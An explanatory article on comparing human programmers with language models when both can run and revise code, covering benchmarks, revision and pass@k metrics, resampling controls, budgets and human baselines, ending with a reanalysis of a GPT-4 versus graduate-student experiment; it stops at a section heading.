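# Comparing human programmers and language models when both can run their code and revise it

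## Writing code by running it and fixing it

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a working program from a description in plain English. Researchers usually measure this ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks that a computer can grade, and score the model by the share of tasks it gets right on its first answer. Human programmers usually write something, run it, read what went wrong and change it. A model whose first program is right more often than a person's may therefore not be the better programmer once both can run and correct their code.

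First-attempt scores are a poor guide to performance after revision, even among models. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) tested seven language models on 1,034 questions that they had to answer by querying databases. With one try per question, Google's text-bison-001 came first at 11.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 9.1%. When the models had up to ten tries and could see each query's output before writing the next, GPT-4 reached 73.7% and text-bison-001 only 12.9%. Part of GPT-4's gain probably came from exploring the database rather than from repairing mistakes, but the first ranking still didn't predict the second. *CODEBENCHGEN* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with computer science graduate students and found that GPT-4 led on the first attempt but the students led after several revisions.

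### One function, three submissions

Xie and colleagues print the full history of one short program by a participant in their experiment. The task is to write a function (a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result) called `monitors`, which reports the accuracy of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The instructions require a list containing one tuple, a short fixed sequence such as a label and a number.

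The function counts as working if it passes a unit test, a small program that calls the function and compares the result with the expected one. The test here builds a classifier, calls `monitors` with no inputs, and checks that the result is a list, that the list has one item, and that the item starts with the label "acc".

In the first submission, `monitors` called `feed_forward` to compute the classifier's predictions. The program crashed and Python printed a traceback, which lists the lines that were running at the time and ends with the error, as described on the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* page. The last line was `TypeError: feed_forward() missing 1 required positional argument: 'x'`. `feed_forward` needs data to work on, but the test calls `monitors` without any, so `monitors` had none to pass along.

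The participant deleted the call and submitted again. `monitors` ran to the end, but the test crashed on the result with the message `'NoneType' object is not subscriptable`. The list contained `None`, Python's value for nothing, where there should have been a tuple. This second traceback is harder to use because it shows only lines from the test, not from `monitors`. However, it does show the test line that crashed, which contains the label "acc".

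For the third submission the participant changed one line, from `acc_list.append(x.accuracy(outputs))` to `acc_list.append(('acc', x.accuracy(outputs)))`, and the program passed.

A submission is a program that someone hands over for testing, and a revision is any later submission, written after seeing the earlier one's results. This participant needed two revisions, so the task counts as a failure in the first-attempt pass rate and as a success in the pass rate after two revisions.

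Neither the instructions nor the surrounding code mentions the label "acc". A programmer who understood the task perfectly and wrote "accuracy" would have failed, and would have had to run the test to find out why. Execution feedback, which is what a programmer or a model learns from running code, revealed the participant's mistakes and also a requirement that the description had left out. One example can't show how common this is, but where it happens, getting the code right on the first attempt depends partly on a lucky guess.

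The participant also saw the results of the same tests that decided the grade. This is a weakness, because a function that ignored the classifier and always returned "acc" with a zero beside it would pass all three checks. Some experiments therefore show programmers or models the results of only some tests while they work, and keep the rest hidden for the final grade. In *ECCO* (2024), a study of whether models can make programs faster without breaking them, the revision loop runs each draft only on a public set of tests. The model then receives the draft's running time and memory use if it passes, or the error log if it fails.

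Two revisions are few by professional standards. In *Edit-Run Behavior in Programming and Debugging*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2021) analysed 28 hours of video of 11 professional developers streaming their work on open source projects. They counted edit-run cycles, which start with reading or changing code and end with running it. The developers went through an average of seven cycles before fixing a defect, at about a minute per cycle. They ran code less often while writing new code, about twice per stretch of work, with a mean of three minutes per cycle. The sample was small and limited to developers who stream their work, so it is not representative, and the spread was wide (the middle half of the debugging episodes took between one and nine cycles). Still, these developers had at least seven years of open source experience, and they routinely ran unfinished code.

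### How a model takes part

A language model cannot run code by itself. It continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a set of probabilities. A complete output is called a sample, and two samples from the same prompt may be different programs.

To let a model revise, experimenters write a second program around it. This outer program sends the model the task description, takes the sample that comes back and runs it against the tests. If a test fails, it adds the failed program and the test results to the prompt and asks for another sample. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 its revisions in this way. Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *CONVCODEWORLD*, write the step as a formula:

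*C*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*x*; *C*ₜ; *Ω*ₜ)

Here *x* is the problem description, *C*ₜ is the program at turn *t*, *Ω*ₜ is the feedback on that program, and *M* is the model. *M* has no subscript because the model doesn't change between turns, so it can learn from a failure only through the prompt. A student can apply a lesson from one task to the next, whereas the model in this set-up starts each task afresh.

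This is a fixed loop, meaning that the experimenters decide in advance what gets run, when, and what ends the process. In an agent, the model makes those choices. *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. It calls systems that follow "predefined code paths", such as a fixed loop, workflows.

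*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. At each step, the model either writes a final reply or outputs a command to run, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The software around the model runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the model writes a final reply. A single user request can involve hundreds of commands.

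Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works on the same principle. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The model might then run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read those, edit them and run the tests again. It chooses each step based on the one before, rather than following an order set by the software. In ordinary sessions, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the model stops when it judges that the task is complete.

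Letting the model decide when to submit can help or hurt. Yang and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo with and without that choice, with a limit of ten turns in each case. In the fixed loop, which they call "Try Again", the software compared every result with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. In ReAct, the model was prompted to reason between actions and chose when to submit. ReAct did better on the database questions, at 58.7% against 47.3%, and used fewer turns. It did much worse on tasks at a Unix command line, at 20.5% against 46.5%. The prompts also differed, so these differences can't be attributed to the stopping rule alone. But an agent that chooses when to submit has to recognise that its answer is right, while in the fixed loop the software does this for the model.

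Coding models of 2026 normally work as agents that run their code, which makes the phrase "first attempt" ambiguous. An agent may run a dozen drafts before submitting anything. Its first submission is then much more like what a person submits after some time at the keyboard than like an answer nobody has run. Strictly, a first-attempt pass rate counts only answers produced before any feedback.

### Why early benchmarks graded single answers

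The practice of scoring a single answer that the model hasn't run comes largely from HumanEval, a benchmark that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released with Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Codex was an early OpenAI code model, distinct from the company's later agent of the same name. HumanEval has 164 short Python tasks with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. The researchers wrote the tasks by hand because the model's training data, a large part of the public code on GitHub, already contained solutions to many existing problems. For each task, the model sees the first line of a function and a docstring that describes what the function should do, often with an example or two, but it doesn't see the unit tests. One task asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. With one sample per task, Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks.

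Running generated programs to grade them was an improvement. Researchers had mostly scored programs by how closely their text matched a reference solution, and Chen and colleagues showed that wrong programs often scored higher on such a measure than correct ones. However, researchers used the results of the runs only for grading and did not give them back to the model.

Chen and colleagues wrote that drawing many samples and keeping one that passes could approximate the way programmers iterate. With 100 samples per task, Codex solved 70.2% of the tasks. The corresponding measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* independent samples passes all the tests. This approximates revision only loosely, because no sample uses information from earlier failures. On the `monitors` task, every new sample would have had to guess "acc" again.

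Chen and colleagues also had a practical reason to measure how often a single answer is right. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. An autocomplete tool has no unit tests for choosing between samples, and they wanted to show the user one suggestion rather than an overwhelming number.

Scoring only the first attempt is a less sensible way to compare a model with a person. Xie and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to write a complete, detailed solution at the first attempt, while people began with something short and added to it. Submitting a rough version to see what happens is a normal way to work, but a first-attempt score counts it as a failure. The format can be unfair to models too, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a model that has to write its whole answer without running any of it has no chance to recover from a typo. In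 2025, Han and colleagues wrote that most existing benchmarks still gave the model one attempt.

### Two subjects that look similar

Studies of people who program with a model's help address a different question from studies that compare people and models working separately. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that they are part of the loop and can interrupt or redirect the model at any point. When they do, the finished program is joint work, so its quality doesn't measure the skill of the user or the model alone.

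Some benchmarks imitate this partnership with a simulated user. *When Benchmarks Talk* (2025) tested ten models on three benchmarks with several kinds of simulated feedback, which often changed the models' relative performance. Han and colleagues used GPT-4o as the simulated user and, in the most generous condition, let it see the correct solution while it wrote its advice. With that advice and compiler messages, GPT-4 went from solving 46.0% of tasks at the start to 92.5% after ten turns. Han and colleagues checked that the advice did not give the solution away, but the second figure still reflects expert guidance that a student working alone from a traceback does not have.

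Much of the research on revision compares models with each other. In *PROBE* (2026), compiler feedback raised pass@1 by 0.05 on average, with the largest gain in Rust, whose compiler gives detailed error messages. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), all four models beat their single-attempt rates after seeing error messages and details of failed tests. The 32 tasks were ones that models had failed most often, so some of the improvement would probably have come from trying again without feedback. Results like these can rank models, but comparing a model with programmers requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Without one, it is unclear whether a student would gain more or less than 0.05 from the same compiler feedback.

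## What each side is given, and how revisions are scored

Human baselines and model scores both describe performance under particular conditions. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Firestone's distinction between performance, which is what a test records, and competence, which is the ability behind it. If people and machines take a test under different conditions, one side can perform worse without being less able. Designing a coding comparison involves several decisions, most of which help one side: who the people are, what tools each side may use, how much a failed run reveals, what penalty, if any, another submission carries, and who decides when to stop.

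### The people and their effort

Familiarity with the code makes a large difference. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed two groups of people on a small set of real issues from the codebase of their own organisation, METR, which tests AI models. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix an issue as the people who maintained the code. The researchers also used the time people took to predict how often AI agents would succeed. The agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted.

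The comparison therefore favours the model when the people recruited are outsiders, and favours people when they are maintainers. Either group can be the right baseline, depending on whether a company wants to know if a model could do a contractor's work or a maintainer's.

Human scores also depend on how hard the participants try. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models, points out that too little time, poor tools or weak incentives can make a human baseline artificially low. A model needs no incentive, but a careless prompt or a missing tool also lowers its score. Researchers favour the model if they spend weeks improving its prompt but pay the human participants a flat fee.

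*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) points out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring, so long sessions favour the model. A short series of related tasks favours people over a model in a fixed loop, because only people can carry lessons from one task to the next.

### Tools

Programmers normally have an editor, a debugger (a tool that pauses a program and shows the values of its variables), documentation and a search engine. A model in a fixed loop has only its prompt. Cowley and colleagues cite Firestone's advice to "limit machines like humans" and "limit humans like machines". Researchers can follow this advice by giving the model more tools or taking some away from people.

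If people can run code only by submitting it, every small experiment uses up a submission. This favours a model in a fixed loop, which never had any other way to run code. If people can run code privately and the model can't, the comparison favours the people, because their first submission may come after an hour of debugging and still be scored as a first attempt.

When the model is an agent, its debugging can be hidden. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1, which could run and improve its code repeatedly within a single sample.

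Web access probably helps people more than it helps a model trained on much of the public web, but it also lets people ask a chatbot. If they do, the result is no longer a human baseline. In the sample wording in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, participants have unrestricted internet access "excluding AI assistance tools".

### What a failed run reveals

Execution feedback can range from a single word to several pages. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) compared four levels of detail. The least detailed was a bare pass or fail. The second listed the failed tests, with the expected and actual values and any traceback, and the third added the passing tests. The most detailed was debugger output showing the values of variables at intermediate points in the program.

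Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, put limits on what such feedback can tell a programmer. They imagine a program with one faulty line, *L*, and measure how many bits of uncertainty about *L* the feedback removes. If 32 lines are equally likely to be at fault, finding the right one takes 5 bits. For a given program and test,

*I*(*L*; *b*) ≤ *I*(*L*; *y*) ≤ *I*(*L*; *τ*)

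where *b* is the verdict, *y* is the value the program returned, *τ* is the full trace of the run, and *I* is the number of bits that each one provides about *L*. The order follows because the trace determines the returned value, and the returned value determines the verdict.

A pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit of information, and usually far less. With 1,000 equally likely corrections, identifying the right one takes about 10 bits. A failed attempt rules out only one correction, which provides about 0.0014 bits. Someone who gets only verdicts therefore has to rely mostly on understanding the problem.

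A bare verdict therefore favours whichever side can find a failing input without help. A model in a fixed loop can't invent test cases and run them, but a person with an editor can, and so can an agent. For example, o3, a successor to o1, often wrote a slow but simple solution and compared its outputs with those of its faster program.

It is harder to say which side gains from detailed feedback. A model can read a long trace in seconds, which ought to favour it, but a trace can contain more information than its reader can use. Adnan and Kuhn got more repairs on one benchmark by showing models the trace of one failing test than the traces of all the failing tests.

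Both sides should get the same feedback, however detailed it is. Le, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* that if one run happens to produce a direct hint and another a vague one, the score partly measures the hints. Their benchmark grades hints on a six-level scale. A hint at the lowest level describes only a symptom, such as output that is larger than expected. The second level adds the kind of input that causes the failure, the fourth points to the suspicious part of the code, and the sixth tells the model how to implement the fix. The model never sees the hidden tests.

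### The price of another submission

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, a wrong submission carries almost no penalty. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes the 2025 rules. There were six problems, each divided into subtasks, and contestants could make up to 50 submissions per problem. For each subtask, only a contestant's best score across all submissions counted.

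Resubmission without penalty favours the side that can write candidate programs faster. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a model worked on these problems in up to 50 rounds per subtask, writing 40 candidate programs in each round, and reached a gold-medal score. That allowed up to 2,000 programs per subtask, more than any contestant could write in the time available.

If wrong submissions carry a penalty, trial and error lowers the score, so the result moves back towards the first-attempt pass rate. This helps whichever side is more often right the first time, which was GPT-4 in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

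### Who decides when to stop

A fixed loop continues until the program passes or the budget runs out. A person can get bored and leave, so comparing a model in a fixed loop with human volunteers favours the model. Letting the model choose when to stop removes this advantage, but then the score depends partly on the model's persistence. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested models on proving that programs written in Rust are correct. When the models could choose when to stop, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 gave up much more readily than Anthropic's Sonnet models.

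Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1 and classified 16 as cases where the model gave up too early. They classified 8 of 31 failed runs by an older version of GPT-4 the same way. The models might have been able to complete some of those tasks. A study designer can check for this by telling both sides to continue until time runs out, or at least by recording why each attempt ended.

### Counting solved tasks

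The simplest measure of revision is the pass rate after *r* revisions:

*S*(*r*) = (tasks solved by one of the first *r* + 1 submissions) / (all tasks)

*S*(0) is the first-attempt pass rate. *S*(*r*) can't fall as *r* grows, because a solved task stays solved. The difference *S*(*r*) − *S*(0) is the gain from revising. The recovery rate divides this gain by the share of tasks that the first submission failed:

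recovery rate = (*S*(*r*) − *S*(0)) / (1 − *S*(0))

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, measured both on HumanEval, the set of 164 short Python tasks. Each model had one first attempt and up to four revisions, with the error message in the prompt. Results for four of the seven models were:

| Model | *S*(0) | *S*(1) | *S*(2) | *S*(4) | Gain in points | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
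| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 90.2% | 17.1 | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 9.8 | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 89.6% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 10.4 | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 4.9 | 40.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired a larger share of its failures. Pro had twice as many failures to repair (44 against 22), and some of them were probably not programming mistakes. Arimbur reports that Pro's written-out reasoning sometimes prevented the software from extracting its code, which would lower *S*(0) and leave failures that were easy to repair later.

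The recovery rate has a similar problem when used to compare people with models, because the two sides fail different tasks. If a model solves all the easy tasks on the first attempt, it has only hard ones left to recover. A person who submits a rough draft for every task will fail some easy ones and then fix them, so their recovery rate could be higher even if the model were just as good at debugging. Giving both sides the same broken programs would test debugging more fairly, but it would no longer measure how well each side fixes its own mistakes.

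### Why five samples differ from four revisions

Pass@*k*, the measure for *k* independent samples, needs a little more care to compute. Chen and colleagues generated *n* = 200 samples for each task, counted the number *c* that passed, and estimated pass@*k* for that task as

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* samples picked at random from the *n* all fail. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

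For example, suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task and 2 pass. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10, and 56 of them include neither of the passing programs, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Chen and colleagues show that their formula is right on average. They also show that using the observed pass rate of 20% to compute 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 67% here, produces estimates that are too low on average.

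Pass@5 and *S*(4) both allow five programs per task, but only *S*(4) lets the model see why its earlier programs failed. Pass@5 rewards variety, because five similar programs are likely to fail together. *S*(4) also rewards learning from the failures. Either score can be higher. For example, a model that misreads its error messages or keeps revising a bad first idea may do better on Pass@5.

People have no real equivalent of pass@5, because a person cannot forget a failed attempt before making the next one. Five people submitting once each would come close, but their result would describe the group rather than any one programmer.

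Contests need a further distinction, because a model may write many more programs than it submits. OpenAI's report recalls that the AlphaCode systems generated up to a million programs per problem and submitted ten. Zheng and colleagues use a measure called pass *n*@*k*, which is the chance that at least one of *n* submissions is correct when the model has generated *k* programs in total. (Here *n* counts submissions, while in the formula above it counted samples.)

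The best number of revision turns depended on the measure. Llama 3.1 70B had ten attempts per problem, each of which could include several turns of revision. Pass@10 kept rising as the limit on turns increased, but every extra turn also meant more programs. With the total fixed at 100 programs and 10 submissions, attempts of at most three turns gave the best results.

### How much of the gain comes from feedback

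A model that solves more tasks after revising may have learned from its errors, or it may have benefited from more tries. To separate the two, researchers use a resampling control, in which the model gets the same number of tries but no feedback.

In an invented example, a model solves 40 of 100 tasks with its first program and 58 after four revisions, so revising seems to add 18 tasks. With resampling, the model instead writes five programs from scratch for each task without seeing any errors, and the task counts as solved if any of the five passes. It solves 52 tasks this way. Extra tries alone therefore add 12 tasks, and feedback accounts for only 6 of the 18. The recovery rate is 30% for revision (18 of the 60 initial failures) and 20% for resampling (12 of 60).

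The 6 is a net figure, so revision might, for example, have solved 10 tasks that resampling missed and missed 4 that resampling solved. Revision does miss some tasks that resampling solves, because a model that keeps revising a bad first program never starts over. Adnan and Kuhn collected 1,014 BigCodeBench cases in which a model's first program and five revisions had all failed. Six fresh samples per case, written without feedback, solved 227 of them.

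Arimbur ran a control of this kind for four models. Qwen3 32B passed 92.7% of the tasks with either four revisions or five fresh samples, so error messages brought it no net gain. Llama 3.3 70B did better with revision, at 93.3% against 90.9%. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with fresh samples, at 79.9% against 76.8%. The control was not exact, because the fresh samples were generated at a more random setting and the revisions at the most predictable one. The differences therefore mix the effects of feedback and randomness. The 2.4-point gap for Llama 3.3 70B also amounts to only four of the 164 tasks.

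People can't take part in such a control, for the same reason that they have no pass@5. If a group of students solved 18 more tasks after four revisions, there would be no direct way to measure how many they would have solved by starting again without the error messages. Subtracting the resampling gain from the model's total but not from the students' would be unfair to the model. A comparison with people therefore has to use *S*(*r*) for both sides, though the control can still show where a model's gain came from.

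### Scoring by tokens

The same number of programs can take more work when a model revises, because it has to process its failed program and the error message, and it may write an explanation of the bug before it writes any code. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, argue that self-repair is only worthwhile if it beats generating more new programs with the same amount of computation.

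The first version of their paper used a measure called pass@*t*, where *t* is a number of tokens. For each way of dividing the work between first drafts and revisions, they estimated two quantities:

pass@*t* = the probability that at least one program passes, at *t* = the expected number of tokens generated

A graph of pass rate against tokens shows each revision strategy as a point and resampling as a curve over different numbers of samples. Revision helps if its point lies above the curve at the same number of tokens. The later version mainly counts programs instead of tokens. A model that writes 10 first drafts and revises each one once produces up to 20 programs, so the fair comparison is pass@20. Olausson and colleagues report the same overall trends when they count tokens.

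Details of the counting can still decide which method wins. In Arimbur's experiment, Qwen3 reached 92.7% with 102,000 tokens when it revised and 223,000 when it resampled, which makes revision look twice as efficient. But the revision loop stopped as soon as a program passed, whereas resampling used five samples on every task, including the easy ones. Judging by the round in which each task was solved, revision took 225 calls to the model and resampling took 820, or roughly 450 and 270 tokens per call. If resampling had also stopped at the first success, it might well have used fewer tokens than revision.

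Pass@*t* counts only the tokens a model generates, while Arimbur's totals also include the prompt, which gets longer with every failed program. Neither count works for people, who don't produce tokens, so comparing them with models requires a budget measured in something both use.

### Equal attempts, equal hours or equal cost

Every such budget favors one side. In a second invented example, a programmer and a model work on the same 100 tasks. The programmer earns $60 an hour and takes 10 minutes per submission, so each submission costs $10. The model takes one minute and costs $2 per submission. For simplicity, each side uses its full budget on every task.

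| Budget per task | Programmer solves | Model solves | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 submission each | 35 | 45 | Model |
| 5 submissions each | 70 | 60 | Programmer |
| 50 minutes each | 70 (5 submissions) | 75 (50 submissions) | Model |
| $50 each | 70 (5 submissions) | 68 (25 submissions) | Programmer |

Neither side's ability changes from row to row. Counted in attempts, the side that was behind takes the lead somewhere between the first submission and the fifth, at a point called a crossover. If the model's price halved, $50 would buy 50 of its submissions, and the side that is behind in the last row would lead there too.

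A system's score can depend heavily on how many submissions it is allowed. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 trained further for programming contests, in the 2024 IOI under the same conditions as the contestants, with ten hours and up to 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The score rose because the system no longer had to select 50 of its 10,000 candidate programs without confirmation of which were correct, and could submit them all for the judge to test.

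An equal number of attempts favours the side that puts more work into each one, such as a person who thinks for an hour before submitting or an agent that tests a dozen drafts first. Equal hours usually favour the model, partly because it writes faster and partly because many copies of it can run at once. OpenAI's system and the contestants had the same ten hours, but no contestant could produce 10,000 candidates. Speed also matters when comparing two models. *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026) gave a small model the time a larger one needed to write one program, which was enough for the small model to write seven in Python or six in C#.

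Equal cost is the most useful basis of comparison for someone deciding whom to hire or what to buy, but the result depends on wages and prices and goes out of date when they change. Tokens are a poor substitute for money. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) gave two systems equal token budgets, but one cost $9.77 per million tokens and the other $2.68, and the first cost about 3.7 times as much to run. The paper also compared them at equal spending, about $392 each, and the more expensive system still did better. In the invented example, correcting for cost in this way would have changed the winner.

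The best remedy is to publish the whole curve, with the time and cost of each submission, rather than a single pair of pass rates at a budget the designer chose. Readers can then apply the budget that matters to them and see whether, and where, one side overtakes the other.

### What a human baseline should include

Cowley and colleagues reviewed how machine learning researchers had measured human performance, and found that well-known claims of machines outperforming humans sometimes had very little evidence behind them. Studies left out how many people took part, how researchers had recruited them or how much their results varied. One comparison of humans and machines at classifying images used a single person.

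They propose that researchers design the test with the differences between human and machine abilities in mind, give both sides the same or closely matched items, and follow the normal practice of psychology experiments. The last principle means running a small pilot to check that people understand the task, varying the order of the items, recruiting people from outside the research team, and reporting the spread of results as well as the average. For a coding study, a pilot would also show whether participants could use the submission system. Otherwise, they could lose their first few attempts to unfamiliar software.

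*STREAM (ChemBio)* turns similar advice into a checklist. A report should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how researchers recruited them. It should give the human results with a measure of uncertainty and note any differences between the people's test and the model's. It should also state how much time people had, what resources they could use, what motivated them and how long they typically spent on a question. The standard applies to tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but nothing in this list is specific to those subjects. The checklist covers only reporting, so a badly designed baseline could meet every requirement if the report described it fully.

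On sample size, the standard follows recommendations that Wei and colleagues published in 2025. Ideally, researchers should do a power calculation to work out in advance how many participants they need to detect a difference of a given size. The number of tasks matters too. With 100 tasks, a pass rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the two-task lead in the last row of the invented table could easily be chance. Using the same tasks for both sides usually narrows the margin, but neither that nor adding tasks accounts for differences between people when the sample is only five graduate students from one laboratory.

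Good human baselines take many hours of skilled work. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. 21 of the 169 tasks had no human attempts, so the researchers had to estimate how long those would take. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the researchers based most task times on successful attempts alone.

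Many researchers report much less than this. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports on 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 included human baselines, and only one of those stated a time limit. When people can revise their work, the time limit may be their only budget. If a report omits it, readers can't tell whether people stopped because they were stuck or because time ran out.

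## The CodeBenchGen experiment: GPT-4 and graduate students on 64 tasks

Xie and colleagues mainly set out to build CodeBenchGen, a method for turning ordinary code from GitHub into programming tasks with tests. They had graduate students attempt 64 of these tasks to check that people could solve them, then gave GPT-4 the same tasks and let it revise its answers too. They used gpt-4-0125-preview, a version from January 2024 that far more capable models have since replaced.

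### How GitHub functions became tasks

To build their benchmark, Xie and colleagues sampled 5,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a 2019 dataset of functions from public GitHub repositories, and downloaded the file that each one came from. They dropped functions with no working link to a file and functions that read or wrote files, which left 4,079.

A function taken out of its repository often won't run, because it depends on other files, websites or libraries. GPT-4 therefore rewrote each piece of code to run in isolation, under instructions to change as little as possible. For one function that sent requests to a website, GPT-4 added a stand-in that returns a made-up reply, so the function could run without a network connection.

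GPT-4 then wrote tests for each function, with at least three checks. Software ran the function against its tests, and if something failed, GPT-4 could debug the function, the surrounding code or the tests. At first 1,260 functions passed. Three rounds of debugging with this execution feedback raised the number to 2,343, nearly doubling the number of usable tasks.

Finally, GPT-4 wrote the instructions, which state what each function does, what it takes in and what it returns. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, supplied extra tests for about 70% of the tasks. Xie and colleagues removed tasks that contained potentially destructive code or that failed in a shared set-up, which left 1,931 of the 4,079 tasks (47%). They named this benchmark Exec-CSN.

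In each task, the solver gets the instructions, the rest of the file and the first line of a function, and has to write the function's body. The reference solutions are short, averaging 74 tokens. One task is to extract the text of tagged sections from a document, using a search pattern already in the file. Another is to rebuild a user's login credentials from a saved string, which requires reading the code that saved them. The tasks in the full benchmark come from 367 repositories and use 293 libraries, so a solver will often meet an unfamiliar library. GPT-4 had the highest first-attempt pass rate of the 12 models on those tasks, at 37.21%.

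### What the students and GPT-4 could do

The participants were volunteer graduate students in computer science. The paper doesn't say how many took part, but they produced results on 64 tasks, with one volunteer assigned to each. They could use any outside resource except AI models, and they did so on half of the tasks, for example by searching the web for a library they didn't know.

After each submission, volunteers saw the test results and could revise their answer or give up. They then rated the task's difficulty, judging that most programmers could solve 39% of the tasks quickly, that 44% required some effort, and that 17% needed a professional or great effort.

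GPT-4 worked in a fixed loop that allowed up to four revisions. Its first prompt contained the instructions and the code but not the tests. GPT-4 couldn't search the web, run code outside the loop, or abandon a task.

Under these rules, both sides got reasonably similar feedback, since each saw test results after every failure. The volunteers had an advantage in tools, and the two sides also differed in how long they could continue.

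### The scores

The table shows the percentage of the 64 tasks that GPT-4 and the graduate students had each solved after each round of revision. Xie and colleagues report the percentages, and the task counts in brackets are calculated from those percentages.

| Revisions | GPT-4 | People | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.63% (26) | 34.38% (22) | GPT-4, by 4 tasks |
| 1 | 50.00% (32) | 43.75% (28) | GPT-4, by 4 |
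| 2 | 51.56% (33) | 57.81% (37) | People, by 4 |
| 3 | 57.81% (37) | 60.94% (39) | People, by 2 |
| 4 | 57.81% (37) | 68.75% (44) | People, by 7 |
| 5 to 17 | not run | 81.25% (52) | |

The graduate students overtook GPT-4 at the second revision. The first round of error messages had helped both sides equally, with each solving six more tasks. GPT-4 then solved five of its 32 remaining tasks over three more revisions, while the students solved 16 of their remaining 36.

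The 64 tasks seem typical of the benchmark, because GPT-4's first-attempt pass rate on them is close to the 37.21% it achieved on all 1,931 tasks. GPT-4's percentages on the 64 correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which suggests that it worked through each task only once. Another run would have produced different programs and probably a slightly different score.

### How much 64 tasks can show

Xie and colleagues give no margins of error for the table, so the intervals and tests below were calculated for this reference from the published percentages.

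After four revisions, people had solved 44 tasks and GPT-4 had solved 37, a gap of about 11 percentage points. If the results on different tasks are independent, an approximate 95% interval for the gap is

(0.688 − 0.578) ± 1.96 × √(0.688 × 0.312 / 64 + 0.578 × 0.422 / 64)

which runs from about −6 to 28 points. On a much larger set of similar tasks, people might have led by a wide margin, or GPT-4 might have been slightly ahead. GPT-4's lead on the first attempt is weaker still. It amounts to 26 tasks against 22, or about 6 points, with an interval of roughly −10 to 23.

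The evidence that people gained more from revising is somewhat stronger. Over four revisions, people solved 22 more tasks and GPT-4 solved 11 more, a difference of 17 percentage points (interval about 2 to 32). The recovery rate, the share of initially failed tasks that were later solved, was 52% for people (22 of 42) and 29% for GPT-4 (11 of 38). This is a difference of 23 points (interval about 3 to 44), but people and GPT-4 were repairing different sets of tasks.

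Even these intervals are probably too narrow. A volunteer who did several tasks brought the same skill and patience to all of them, so the human results aren't fully independent. If eight volunteers did eight tasks each, and results from the same person had a mild correlation of 0.1, the interval for the difference in gains would widen to about −1 to 35 points. The actual width depends on how many people took part, which is one reason to report that number.

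Results for each task would help more than anything else. Both sides attempted the same 64 tasks, and only the tasks that one side solved and the other missed can show which side did better. The totals show that people solved seven more of these tasks than GPT-4 did, but not how many each side solved.

At one extreme, people could have solved every task that GPT-4 solved, plus seven more. If the two sides were equally good, each of those seven tasks would be like a coin toss, and all seven would go the same way only once in 64 times, so this would be good evidence for the people's lead. At the other extreme, people alone could have solved 27 tasks and GPT-4 alone 20. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the lead is statistically significant only if GPT-4 solved no more than one task that people missed. Two such different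 solvers seem unlikely to overlap so closely, but the paper gives only totals, so readers can't check.

### Why 81% and 58% don't compare

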